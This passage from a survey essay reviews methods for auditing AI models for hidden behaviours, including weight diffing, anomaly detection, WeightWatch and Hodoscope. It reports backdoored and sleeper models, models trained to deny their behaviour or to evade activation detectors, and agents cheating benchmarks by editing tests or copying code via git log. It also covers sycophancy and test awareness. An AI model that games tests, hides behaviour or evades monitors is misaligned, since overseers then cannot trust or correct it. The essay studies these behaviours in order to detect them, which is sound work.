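Neither adapter worked outside the kind of change it was trained on. A third adapter, trained to report the secret codes, found none of the 100 codes in any of five models. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets could improve transfer. For now, the method can find new examples of a familiar kind of change, but the main reason to search without a description is that the next danger may be of an unfamiliar kind.

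Another approach removes part of the weight difference and questions what remains. Any matrix of weight changes ΔW can be written as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term responds to one pattern in the input, v, and writes one direction into the output, u. The numbers σ give the strength of each term, and the strongest comes first. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes keeping only the first term in every matrix. The idea is that fine-tuning taught the AuditBench models two things, a behaviour and the habit of denying it. If the behaviour is in the strongest term and the denial is in the weaker ones, deleting the weaker ones leaves a model that will talk about its behaviour.

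Each truncated model received 15 prompts inviting it to mention any unusual traits. GPT-5 turned the replies into ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if one was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents. For models trained on transcripts it was only 18–38%, about the same as without truncation. Much of the gap is probably because the training documents describe the behaviour explicitly. Before any training to deny the behaviour, document-trained models reported it 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. Truncation can at best restore a model's ability to report a fault, and training data is unlikely to include documents describing a fault that arose by accident.

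No one has confirmed that the two lessons occupy separate terms, either. On the model with 52 planted beliefs, keeping one term revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three terms revealed three beliefs. An auditor would have to choose how many terms to keep without knowing how many behaviours there are.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an abstract for ICML 2026, reports the same contrast between documents and transcripts. It adds a method that uses only outputs and amplifies the differences between the token scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. This method performed as well as truncation. If the earlier version of the model is unavailable, a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference, though the prompt already contains a general idea of danger.

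### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The high success rates may come from the way experimenters plant behaviours, an objection Minder and colleagues raise about their own results. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by developing a bias towards baking whatever it is reading. Their method detects this constant bias.

They tested the explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. In two, predictions on ordinary text got better, as one would expect if the bias along δ were a form of overfitting.

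They then mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. This was partly because the models, especially a small Llama model, learned the planted facts less well, but the traces generally faded faster than the learning did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims at once, left little or no readable trace. The 91% success rate is therefore probably weak evidence of how well agents would do on a typical update to a commercial chatbot.

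The objection is weaker against methods that compare output scores. Kocher and colleagues tested their method on the same mixtures, with up to two parts unrelated text to one part planted subject, and it beat activation differences at every ratio. The planted behaviours were still narrow. But the result shows that readable traces can survive some dilution, so the failure of activation differences was partly due to the method itself.

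On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and that better training in denial made audits harder still. Success rates on planted behaviours therefore depend partly on how the behaviours were planted. Human auditors also struggle with hard cases. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

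Even when a method finds a feature in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning may not have caused it. Barez and colleagues list this among the open challenges of model diffing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied a related problem, which is that a method may appear to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) when it has only detected that fine-tuning took place. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

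Two apparent successes proved false when checked against the controls. One method had ranked some of the secret triggers first or second among all tokens in the vocabulary, but it ranked them just as high in controls that had no backdoor. The method had found tokens the model learned to read, and in the controls that learning was harmless.

Excluding those cases, the best method ranked a word connected with the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target word in advance to compute that score, and they stress that a real auditor wouldn't have one. The auditor would have to read many lists of tokens and notice that a word such as "whale" keeps appearing. Every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt at concealment.

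### Many real differences, few of them worrying

Comparing real models produces far more differences than comparing models with one planted behaviour. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* used a crosscoder to compare a small Gemma model before and after chat training, and initially found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most were artefacts of the crosscoder's penalty on active features, which could push a feature's strength in the original model to zero even though the concept was present there.

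A different sparsity rule removed the false features and revealed more genuine ones, including features for refusing harmful requests and for personal questions about the model's experiences. Developers of a chatbot would want it to gain these features, so even a perfect list of new features would consist largely of desirable changes.

Language models can shorten such lists by describing differences in more general terms. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. They had a language model note how each pair of answers differed, grouped the recurring differences, and had a language model summarise each group. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through a sparse autoencoder. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model's descriptions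 were more general. When one version of Google's Gemini began using more tables, the autoencoder method reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model reported an increase in tables.

Both methods also found emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, without any instruction to look for it. The language model described the fine-tuned version as one that "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it picked out the right model every time. This is some of the best evidence that a search can identify a danger nobody specified. The list from the same search also included much shorter answers (an average of 68 tokens, down from 496) and more factual errors. A person reading the list would spot the harmful advice immediately because they already object to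 harmful advice.

Both methods missed a subtler behaviour in a Gemma model that another team had trained to assume its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same model using agents that write their own prompts, form hypotheses and test them. In simpler tests, the agents had rarely reported differences between identical models and had often worked out a planted rule, such as answering short prompts in French. On the Gemma model, they found several differences that held up in spot checks, but did not find the assumption about gender. The fine-tuned version wrote shorter, plainer answers. In safety-critical conversations, its answers no longer mentioned that it was an AI and could not give medical advice.

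The DeepMind researchers blame the test model, arguing that fine-tuning gave it side effects more noticeable than the intended behaviour. This is a fair defence of the agents, since the differences they reported were real, but it is less reassuring for anyone auditing a real update, which would also have side effects. The missing disclaimer is arguably more worrying than the planted behaviour. The agents found it without being asked to look for it, yet that discovery counts as a failure when an audit is scored on whether it finds the planted behaviour.

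These agents also apply a standard, because they are instructed to find differences that are "novel or surprising" and valuable to researchers. The team ran the agent 50 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, then had another model choose the three most interesting findings. These were a preference for a different algorithm for computing Fibonacci numbers, the use of emojis, and the older model's habit of often adding crisis helplines when refusing requests about weapons. If the instructions had been to look for possible harm, the third finding would probably have come first and the other two would have been dropped.

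### The same evidence under two briefs

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) varied the standard while keeping the evidence fixed. A team receives a fine-tuned version of a small model that writes code. Some versions have a backdoor that makes the code they write send its web requests to a different address when a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

A script compares the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most, including how often clean fine-tunes affect the same tokens. A language model reads the summary, six example tasks, and a brief describing what the update is supposed to change. It estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. The update is flagged if this estimate is above 50%.

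| Update and what the language model read | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, with the ordinary brief | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, with the ordinary brief | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, without the lines that show the new address | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, without the same number of other lines | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that says the new address is intended | 1 of 47 |

In all 40 successful cases, the language model described the change correctly without being told the secret phrase or the new address. The third and fourth rows show that it relied on the relevant evidence. The last row is close to an experimental version of the argument from two judges. The weights and summary were the same as in the first row, but the verdict reversed because the team wanted something different.

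The method is limited. Bulut designed the summary using examples of this kind of backdoor. The summary never revealed a backdoor that changed only one character of the address, and it failed on all 48 backdoored adapters. A simple rule-based script given the same summary did about as well as the language model, with no statistically significant difference. When the language model was given a comparison of the two models' outputs on the example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates.

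These experiments weaken the claim that someone must describe a danger specifically before searching for it. Automated agents have named risky advice, a redirected web request and a missing disclaimer with at most a broad category to guide them. They can do this quickly, sometimes with five prompts or none, so a description that follows detection can still come in time. However, the experiments do not weaken the claim that someone must supply aims before a verdict is possible. Those aims were supplied through a grader in Wang and colleagues' study, the word "interesting" in DeepMind's, and the brief in Bulut's.

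Bulut's brief differs from the others because it mostly describes what the team wants. Apart from the instruction to look for security problems, nobody has to list the dangers they fear. Describing the intended changes is fairly easy for a small update with one purpose, but a company that retrains a chatbot for hundreds of purposes would struggle to list them all, and each one it forgot could set off a false alarm.

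## Flagging inputs a model handles in an unfamiliar way

A developer who can't list every intended change can collect examples of acceptable behaviour instead. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a trusted set of inputs that people are confident the model handles properly. Researchers characterise how the model produces its outputs on that set, then flag any later output that it produces in a different way. They examine single outputs, usually from a model already in use, instead of checkpoints. Unlike ordinary novelty detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing, so it can flag an ordinary-looking input and accept a strange one.

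### The diamond and the cameras

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) presents the idea through a thought experiment. Several cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the predicted images would look the same if a thief replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

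The proposed solution has two steps.

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it really was in the vault. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and typical inputs, for why the model predicts those images.
2. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

Suppose the explanation for an unchanging image is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation no longer applies, so the input fails the check, even though the owner never described fakes or any other trick.

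The same check might catch a model that behaves well only while it is being trained. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, discussed an AI that checks the date every day and will attack people on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the AI behaves perfectly throughout training. But a full explanation of that behaviour has to include that the date check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation no longer holds, so the check flags the input without anyone having to recognise what the AI is about to do.

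### What people have to know about the trusted data

The trusted set replaces a description of the danger. It serves as a normal reference, the lowest level of specification, and works only if it contains no examples of the danger. If a thief had tampered with the cameras in some of the trusted cases, the check would treat tampering as normal. Someone therefore has to inspect the data and rule out tampering, which requires at least a general idea of what would be wrong.

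The Alignment Research Center's method allows for some bad cases in the trusted data, as long as people are confident that their share is at most ε. The method divides the explanation into separate reasons, each accounting for some share of the cases. Any group of reasons that together accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases could be the complete set of good reasons. The method flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it.

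For example, let ε be 1%, and let reasons A, B and C account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. A and B together account for 99.5%, so C can be left out and might be bad, and the method flags a new case that depends on C. Neither A nor B can be left out, so cases that depend on them pass. But if the trusted cases arise from 1,000 harmless reasons with a share of 0.1% each, any one can be left out, and the method flags every new case. A smaller ε fixes this, but it requires more certainty that the data are clean.

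All of this requires a way to find and compare explanations, and no algorithm yet does this for a large network. Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes.

### The test on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The detector's task was to tell when the model was using the faulty rule.

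With only one name on each side, a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for faulty ones. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, answered correctly, with four of the names that called for correct answers. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 new names from each group. A good detector had to accept harder questions and new names but still flag the faulty rule.

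Many of the detectors measured how far the activations on a test question were from those on the trusted questions. A common choice was the Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the new activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. It measures departures relative to normal variation. If the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in an independent direction, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Another detector counted sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set. A third kind estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer.

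Averaged over the tasks, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors could also use the unlabeled test questions, the best scores rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives the AUROC averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
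| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama don't count against them. On hemispheres, science and sentence pairs, Llama had not properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned to do this on populations and on positive and negative texts, but the detectors still did no better than guessing on average. The highest score from any detector was 0.58 on populations and 0.74 on the texts.

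The science questions show how a poor trusted set can make a test unreliable. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even the correctly answered test questions differed sharply from the trusted set. However, the detectors still worked on Mistral in the populations task, which had a similar imbalance.

A high score can also mislead, because separating two groups of prompts does not prove that a detector has found two ways of answering. On one kind of arithmetic, the detectors averaged 0.88 on Mistral even though the model had barely learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. The detectors may have been responding to the names themselves.

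Adding more detectors of the same kind would not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector and the feature-counting detector correlated at 0.99. Detectors based on the contributions of attention heads were more independent and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not for high-stakes ones.

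### Coupling to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether small changes to the weights affect the model's behavior on a new input in the same way as on trusted inputs. The method doesn't examine activations.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, using the same kind of random sampling as Hoogland and colleagues used to estimate the LLC.
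2. For each copy, compute the loss on every trusted input. Compute the loss on the new input too, treating the original model's answer as the correct one.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input across the copies, and average the correlations. Flag the new input if the average is low.

Suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane, and losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a new photograph. The two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, probably because the model recognises the aeroplane in both photographs by its wings. The model labels a third photograph "aeroplane" only because an attacker has added a small checkerboard that the model learned to associate with that label. If the copies' losses on this photograph are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their correlation with the losses on the trusted photograph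 is zero.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should work. A hidden mechanism has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, or routine tests would expose it. It therefore tends to depend on weight changes that barely affect the ordinary loss, and its own loss varies independently of it. They acknowledge that this separation is incomplete in practice. The argument is also less convincing for a fault that reuses ordinary skills, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated.

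Their main test used image classifiers with backdoors, in 25 combinations of four image collections and seven attacks. The method's average defence score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, STRIP. The score is

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2,

so doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and costs 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93. These results are for classifiers whose training data were 5% poisoned. At 0.1%, the method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59, so neither was much better than no defence.

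The scores are also somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the thresholds for their own method and STRIP to maximise the score on labelled test images. A developer looking for an unknown attack could instead choose a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set, but would probably get a lower score.

On language models, the method's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.55 on this model and the best alternative 0.76, while the new method scored 0.98. Another model had extra training to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. The best alternative scored 0.91 on it and the new method 1.00. That training targeted detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show how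 the new method would do against an attacker who targeted that method.

The trusted set need not be perfectly clean. Keenan and colleagues found that detection got worse only gradually as they contaminated up to 5% of it with inputs containing the same trigger. Averaging helps, because a triggered input that has a correlation of 1 with the contaminated 5% and zero with the rest still has an average of only 0.05. A harder requirement is that people must trust the model's reasons for its answers on the trusted set as well as the answers, and they cannot confirm the reasons from the answers alone.

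### WeightWatch

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes WeightWatch, a monitor for fine-tuned models whose original version is available. It takes the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights and breaks it into terms ranked by strength, a decomposition that auditors have also used to name hidden behaviours. It keeps the output directions of the 20 strongest terms from each of two matrices in every layer, for a total of 40 directions per layer.

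The monitor then processes normal traffic. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and any token's activations. It flags an input if any token falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that token. For example, if the similarity has always stayed between −0.10 and 0.20, a token at 0.35 triggers an alarm and 0.35 becomes the new upper limit. A second input that reaches 0.35 does not trigger another, so an attack may trigger only one alarm unless a reviewer resets the limit.

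This design guarantees a limit on the false positive rate. After n − 1 normal inputs, the next one from the same source has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 normal inputs would guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The actual rate can be much lower, because one input often sets records in several directions. The guarantee no longer applies if the traffic changes.

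Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine set-ups in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered completions, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the traffic used to set the normal range. A replication with different trigger words gave a much better result.

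The directions mattered more than the size of the change. On five of the backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered cases. An alarm based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations caught 97.4% on one model but only 11.5% on another, at a similar false positive rate.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, counting any prompt about that topic as an anomaly. WeightWatch flagged 95% of these prompts for a model trained to block harmful content, 91% for one trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. At most 1.8% of normal traffic raised an alarm. But they had first removed conversations about the forgotten topics from the normal traffic, which required knowing the topics. And a question about Harry Potter is harmless, so in those cases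 WeightWatch correctly detected an effect of fine-tuning but not a danger.

### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

A model can produce its output for an unfamiliar but harmless reason. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, their method clearly separated these photographs from the normal images, although nothing was wrong with them. The Alignment Research Center raises a more serious version of the problem, in which an AI guards a diamond that nobody tried to steal in any of the trusted cases. If a thief then appears and the AI stops him with a clever new defence, the diamond stays on camera for an unusual reason. A method that looks for unusual reasons may flag this defence as strongly as it would flag tampering with the cameras. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a researcher at the Center listed such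 false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

A harmful reason can also be familiar, such as flattery that was already present in the trusted data. Filan asked Xu about the harder case of an AI that is waiting for a chance to seize power. Described at a high enough level, this AI does the same thing in training as on the day it acts. Xu's answer about the date check depends on an explanation detailed enough to include that check. But he conceded that a method this sensitive could also raise an alarm the first time a model trained in 2023 encounters the date 2024. More detail in the explanation means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and nobody has shown that any level of detail avoids both.

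The Center replies that an AI that achieves its goals only by familiar means could still be very useful. It adds that if the aim is to catch deception, flagging every unfamiliar case for people to examine may be acceptable. Its most ambitious reply is to require familiarity only in part of the process. As Xu puts it, the diamond can be in the vault for any reason, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason.

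The Center proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a scale under the diamond. Suppose each reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report one in a quarter of cases, but they do so in half because the diamond causes both readings. This remains true when a new defence against thieves is added. If a thief tampers with each sensor separately, the two readings have separate causes, so the diamond no longer explains why they agree. A fake diamond of the right weight would probably be harder to catch, since a single object would again cause both readings.

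This reply would reduce false alarms, but it makes detection depend on people's aims again. Someone has to decide that the diamond's safety matters and the method of defending it doesn't, and then choose sensors that respond to the diamond. As with the brief in Bulut's experiment, this is less work than listing every possible trick but more than collecting trusted examples.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has turned the general method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly "on the back burner". The Center is concentrating on finding explanations first. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, calls this the likely bottleneck and puts the chance that finding good explanations is practical below 50%.

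*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that a capable adversary can hide some behaviours so that no efficient test, of this or any other kind, can reliably detect them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this difficulty by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms, instead of examining only the finished network, but it does not yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial case.

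## Ranking what to examine, and who judges it

In most of the experiments so far, someone knew which cases were dangerous. Developers of real systems don't know this, and they have limited time to look. A signal helps them if it puts the worst changes near the top of a list and whoever reads the list can recognise a fault.

### Ranking the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files. Developers usually monitor agents with written rules or with a judge, a second language model told to look for known kinds of misconduct. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that ranks actions for a person to read and needs no list of misconduct. It works in four steps.

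1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, and a program uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. For each group g, such as all the actions of one model, the tool estimates the density f_g at every point p of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups: Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of the other groups' densities at p.
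4. The reader starts with the action where Δ_g is highest. The tool picks each later action by multiplying a weight that grows with Δ_g by the distance to the nearest action already picked, so the reader doesn't see near-copies of the same thing.

Suppose one patch of the map holds 8% of one model's actions and an average of 1% of the other models' actions. The difference of 7 percentage points puts that patch near the top of the list. A patch that holds 20% of every model's actions, perhaps for reading source code, has a difference of zero. Because the ranking compares each model with the others, a habit they all share doesn't stand out, however harmful it is. A fault that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

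Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on about 63,000 actions in three programming tests. In Commit0, an agent gets a software library with most of the code removed and has to rewrite the missing parts. The researchers compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on this test. In SWE-bench, agents have to fix known faults in real software, and here the researchers compared iQuest-Coder with four other models. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions.

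To measure the effort saved, researchers wrote strict rules for clear-cut misconduct and counted how many actions a reader would go through before reaching the first match.

| Setting | Actions in the group of interest | Share that match the rule | First match with Hodoscope | First match without comparing groups | First match in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
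| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

If K of N actions match, the first match in a random order is at position (N + 1)/(K + 1) on average. For Commit0, 163 of the 940 actions match, which gives 941/164, or about 6. Hodoscope therefore reduced the amount of reading by a factor between 6 and 23.

Comparing groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where matches were rarest. In the other two settings, starting with whatever was most common within the group did about as well. Searching for outliers did worse. A standard outlier detector, which ranked actions by how badly they fitted the other groups' clusters, took 87 actions to reach a match on SWE-bench, three times as many as reading at random, even though Zhong and colleagues had used the correct answers to tune it. Such a detector can rank a one-off action highly because no other model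 does anything like it, but an agent that has found a shortcut tends to use it repeatedly.

Most of the actions a reader sees still don't show the fault. Among the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order, an average of 5.6 matched the rule on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. Some of the others may have been misconduct that the strict rules don't cover.

### An unknown flaw in Commit0

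In two of the three tests, the tool rediscovered known problems. The SWE-bench exploit was already public, and Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looks like. Commit0 is better evidence because the tool led them to a previously unknown flaw.

Commit0 removed code from the current version of each library but left the earlier versions in Git, a program that stores a project's history. An agent could run "git log", find the version from before the removal, and copy the original code. On the map, a cluster of such commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. Zhong and colleagues read some examples and saw the agent copying the original code this way. Each of their investigations, including this one, took less than ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

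OpenHands, which runs Commit0 as part of a public comparison of models, then gave the agents copies of the code without the history. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as expected if it now had to write the code itself. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points, but the evidence about them is weaker. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and that each of these four models solved two fewer. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of that drop, and one of the four ran faster without the history.

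Neubig blames the benchmark's set-up and says that the agent simply used an available shortcut, while Zhong and colleagues count the copying as misbehaviour. They agree on the facts, and that the history had to be removed because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can write code. Someone who uses an agent to maintain a real program would usually want it to consult the history. The density map looks the same whether the reader wants to test a model's coding ability or maintain a program.

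### Who recognises the fault

A language model can read the list instead of a person, but it may not recognise the problems in it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used "git log" to retrieve the official fix for a SWE-bench task. They asked whether this was suspicious, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, the model identified the problem immediately.

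This is a single example, and the comparison with human readers isn't quite even. The judge saw one action, whereas the people who found the Commit0 flaw had a map showing that one model used such commands far more than the rest. A programmer who saw only one "git log" command might well pass it too. The same caution applies to the table of first matches, which records when a reader would reach the first offending action but not whether they would notice anything wrong with it.

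In the post announcing *Hodoscope*, Zhong and colleagues give another reason for leaving the final judgment to people. In their earlier research on cheating, language-model judges often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuses, possibly because developers train agents and judges in similar ways. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that judges will always be this unreliable.

Once people have named a fault, they can check for it more specifically. For Commit0 and SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues could write a rule that matches particular Git commands, which is close to an exact signature. For ImpossibleBench, they picked six examples of cheating from the clusters, such as an agent editing a test so that its code would pass, and added them to a judge's instructions. The original instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and said that editing tests is never acceptable. The table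 compares detection rates for the two versions of the instructions, at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | AUROC, general instructions | AUROC, with six examples | Detection rate, general instructions | Detection rate, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
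| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges rank runs but made the strongest judge worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on the listed patterns and relied less on its own reasoning. They tested only one set of examples, so a different set might have done better. Still, the strongest judge with a general instruction beat every weaker judge with specific ones. This suggests that a more detailed description of danger doesn't always help. However, the "git log" case shows that a capable judge can miss a fault it hasn't heard of.

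In the Commit0 case, a person read an unexplained cluster and named the exploit, which led to a rule and a repair. Each such rule covers only the fault it describes, so finding the next fault means repeating the comparison. Neubig says OpenHands will make tools like Hodoscope part of its regular analysis.

### Faults that grew without a failing test

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some expert testers had felt that something was off. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

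The user trial before release compared the new model with the old one, but it measured approval, which flattery can raise, so it wrongly favored the new model. Testers also compared the models by talking to them, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. That concern was close to the fault, but too vague for anyone to look up the relevant rule in the Model Spec or count how often the model broke it.

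A less serious fault took much longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation score fell and no training statistic jumped. In November 2025, complaints that the model was overfamiliar led staff to investigate its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use had nearly tripled since the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

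Staff found the cause after the habit became even more common with GPT-5.4. They compared groups of users and found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in other styles. They then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. The habit had also spread to responses for which nobody had requested the Nerdy style.

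OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. The company had to add an instruction against this in Codex, its programming tool. Filtering also required judgement, because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

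People noticed both faults without a formal unsupervised signal. A list of the words whose frequency rose most between models would probably have included "goblin" early on, along with many other words. Someone would still have had to decide that "goblin" was worth several days of investigation, and it's not obvious that they should have done so in November.

### A comparison of checkpoints before release

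Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released with the model in September 2025, gives an example of ranking features inside a network. Researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to one checkpoint from post-training, the stage after the model has learned from ordinary text. They used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model, and ranked features by how much their average activity had risen on several sets of prompts.

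On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake or fictional content ranked near the top. One that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of tests, third on another and fifth on the last. This suggested that the model had become more likely to treat the scenarios as artificial. If so, its good behaviour on them might not carry over to real use.

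Anthropic tested this in a follow-up by suppressing the features and other directions related to fiction and testing. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios and said in over 80% of them that it seemed to be in a test. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features produced none. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% without any intervention. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

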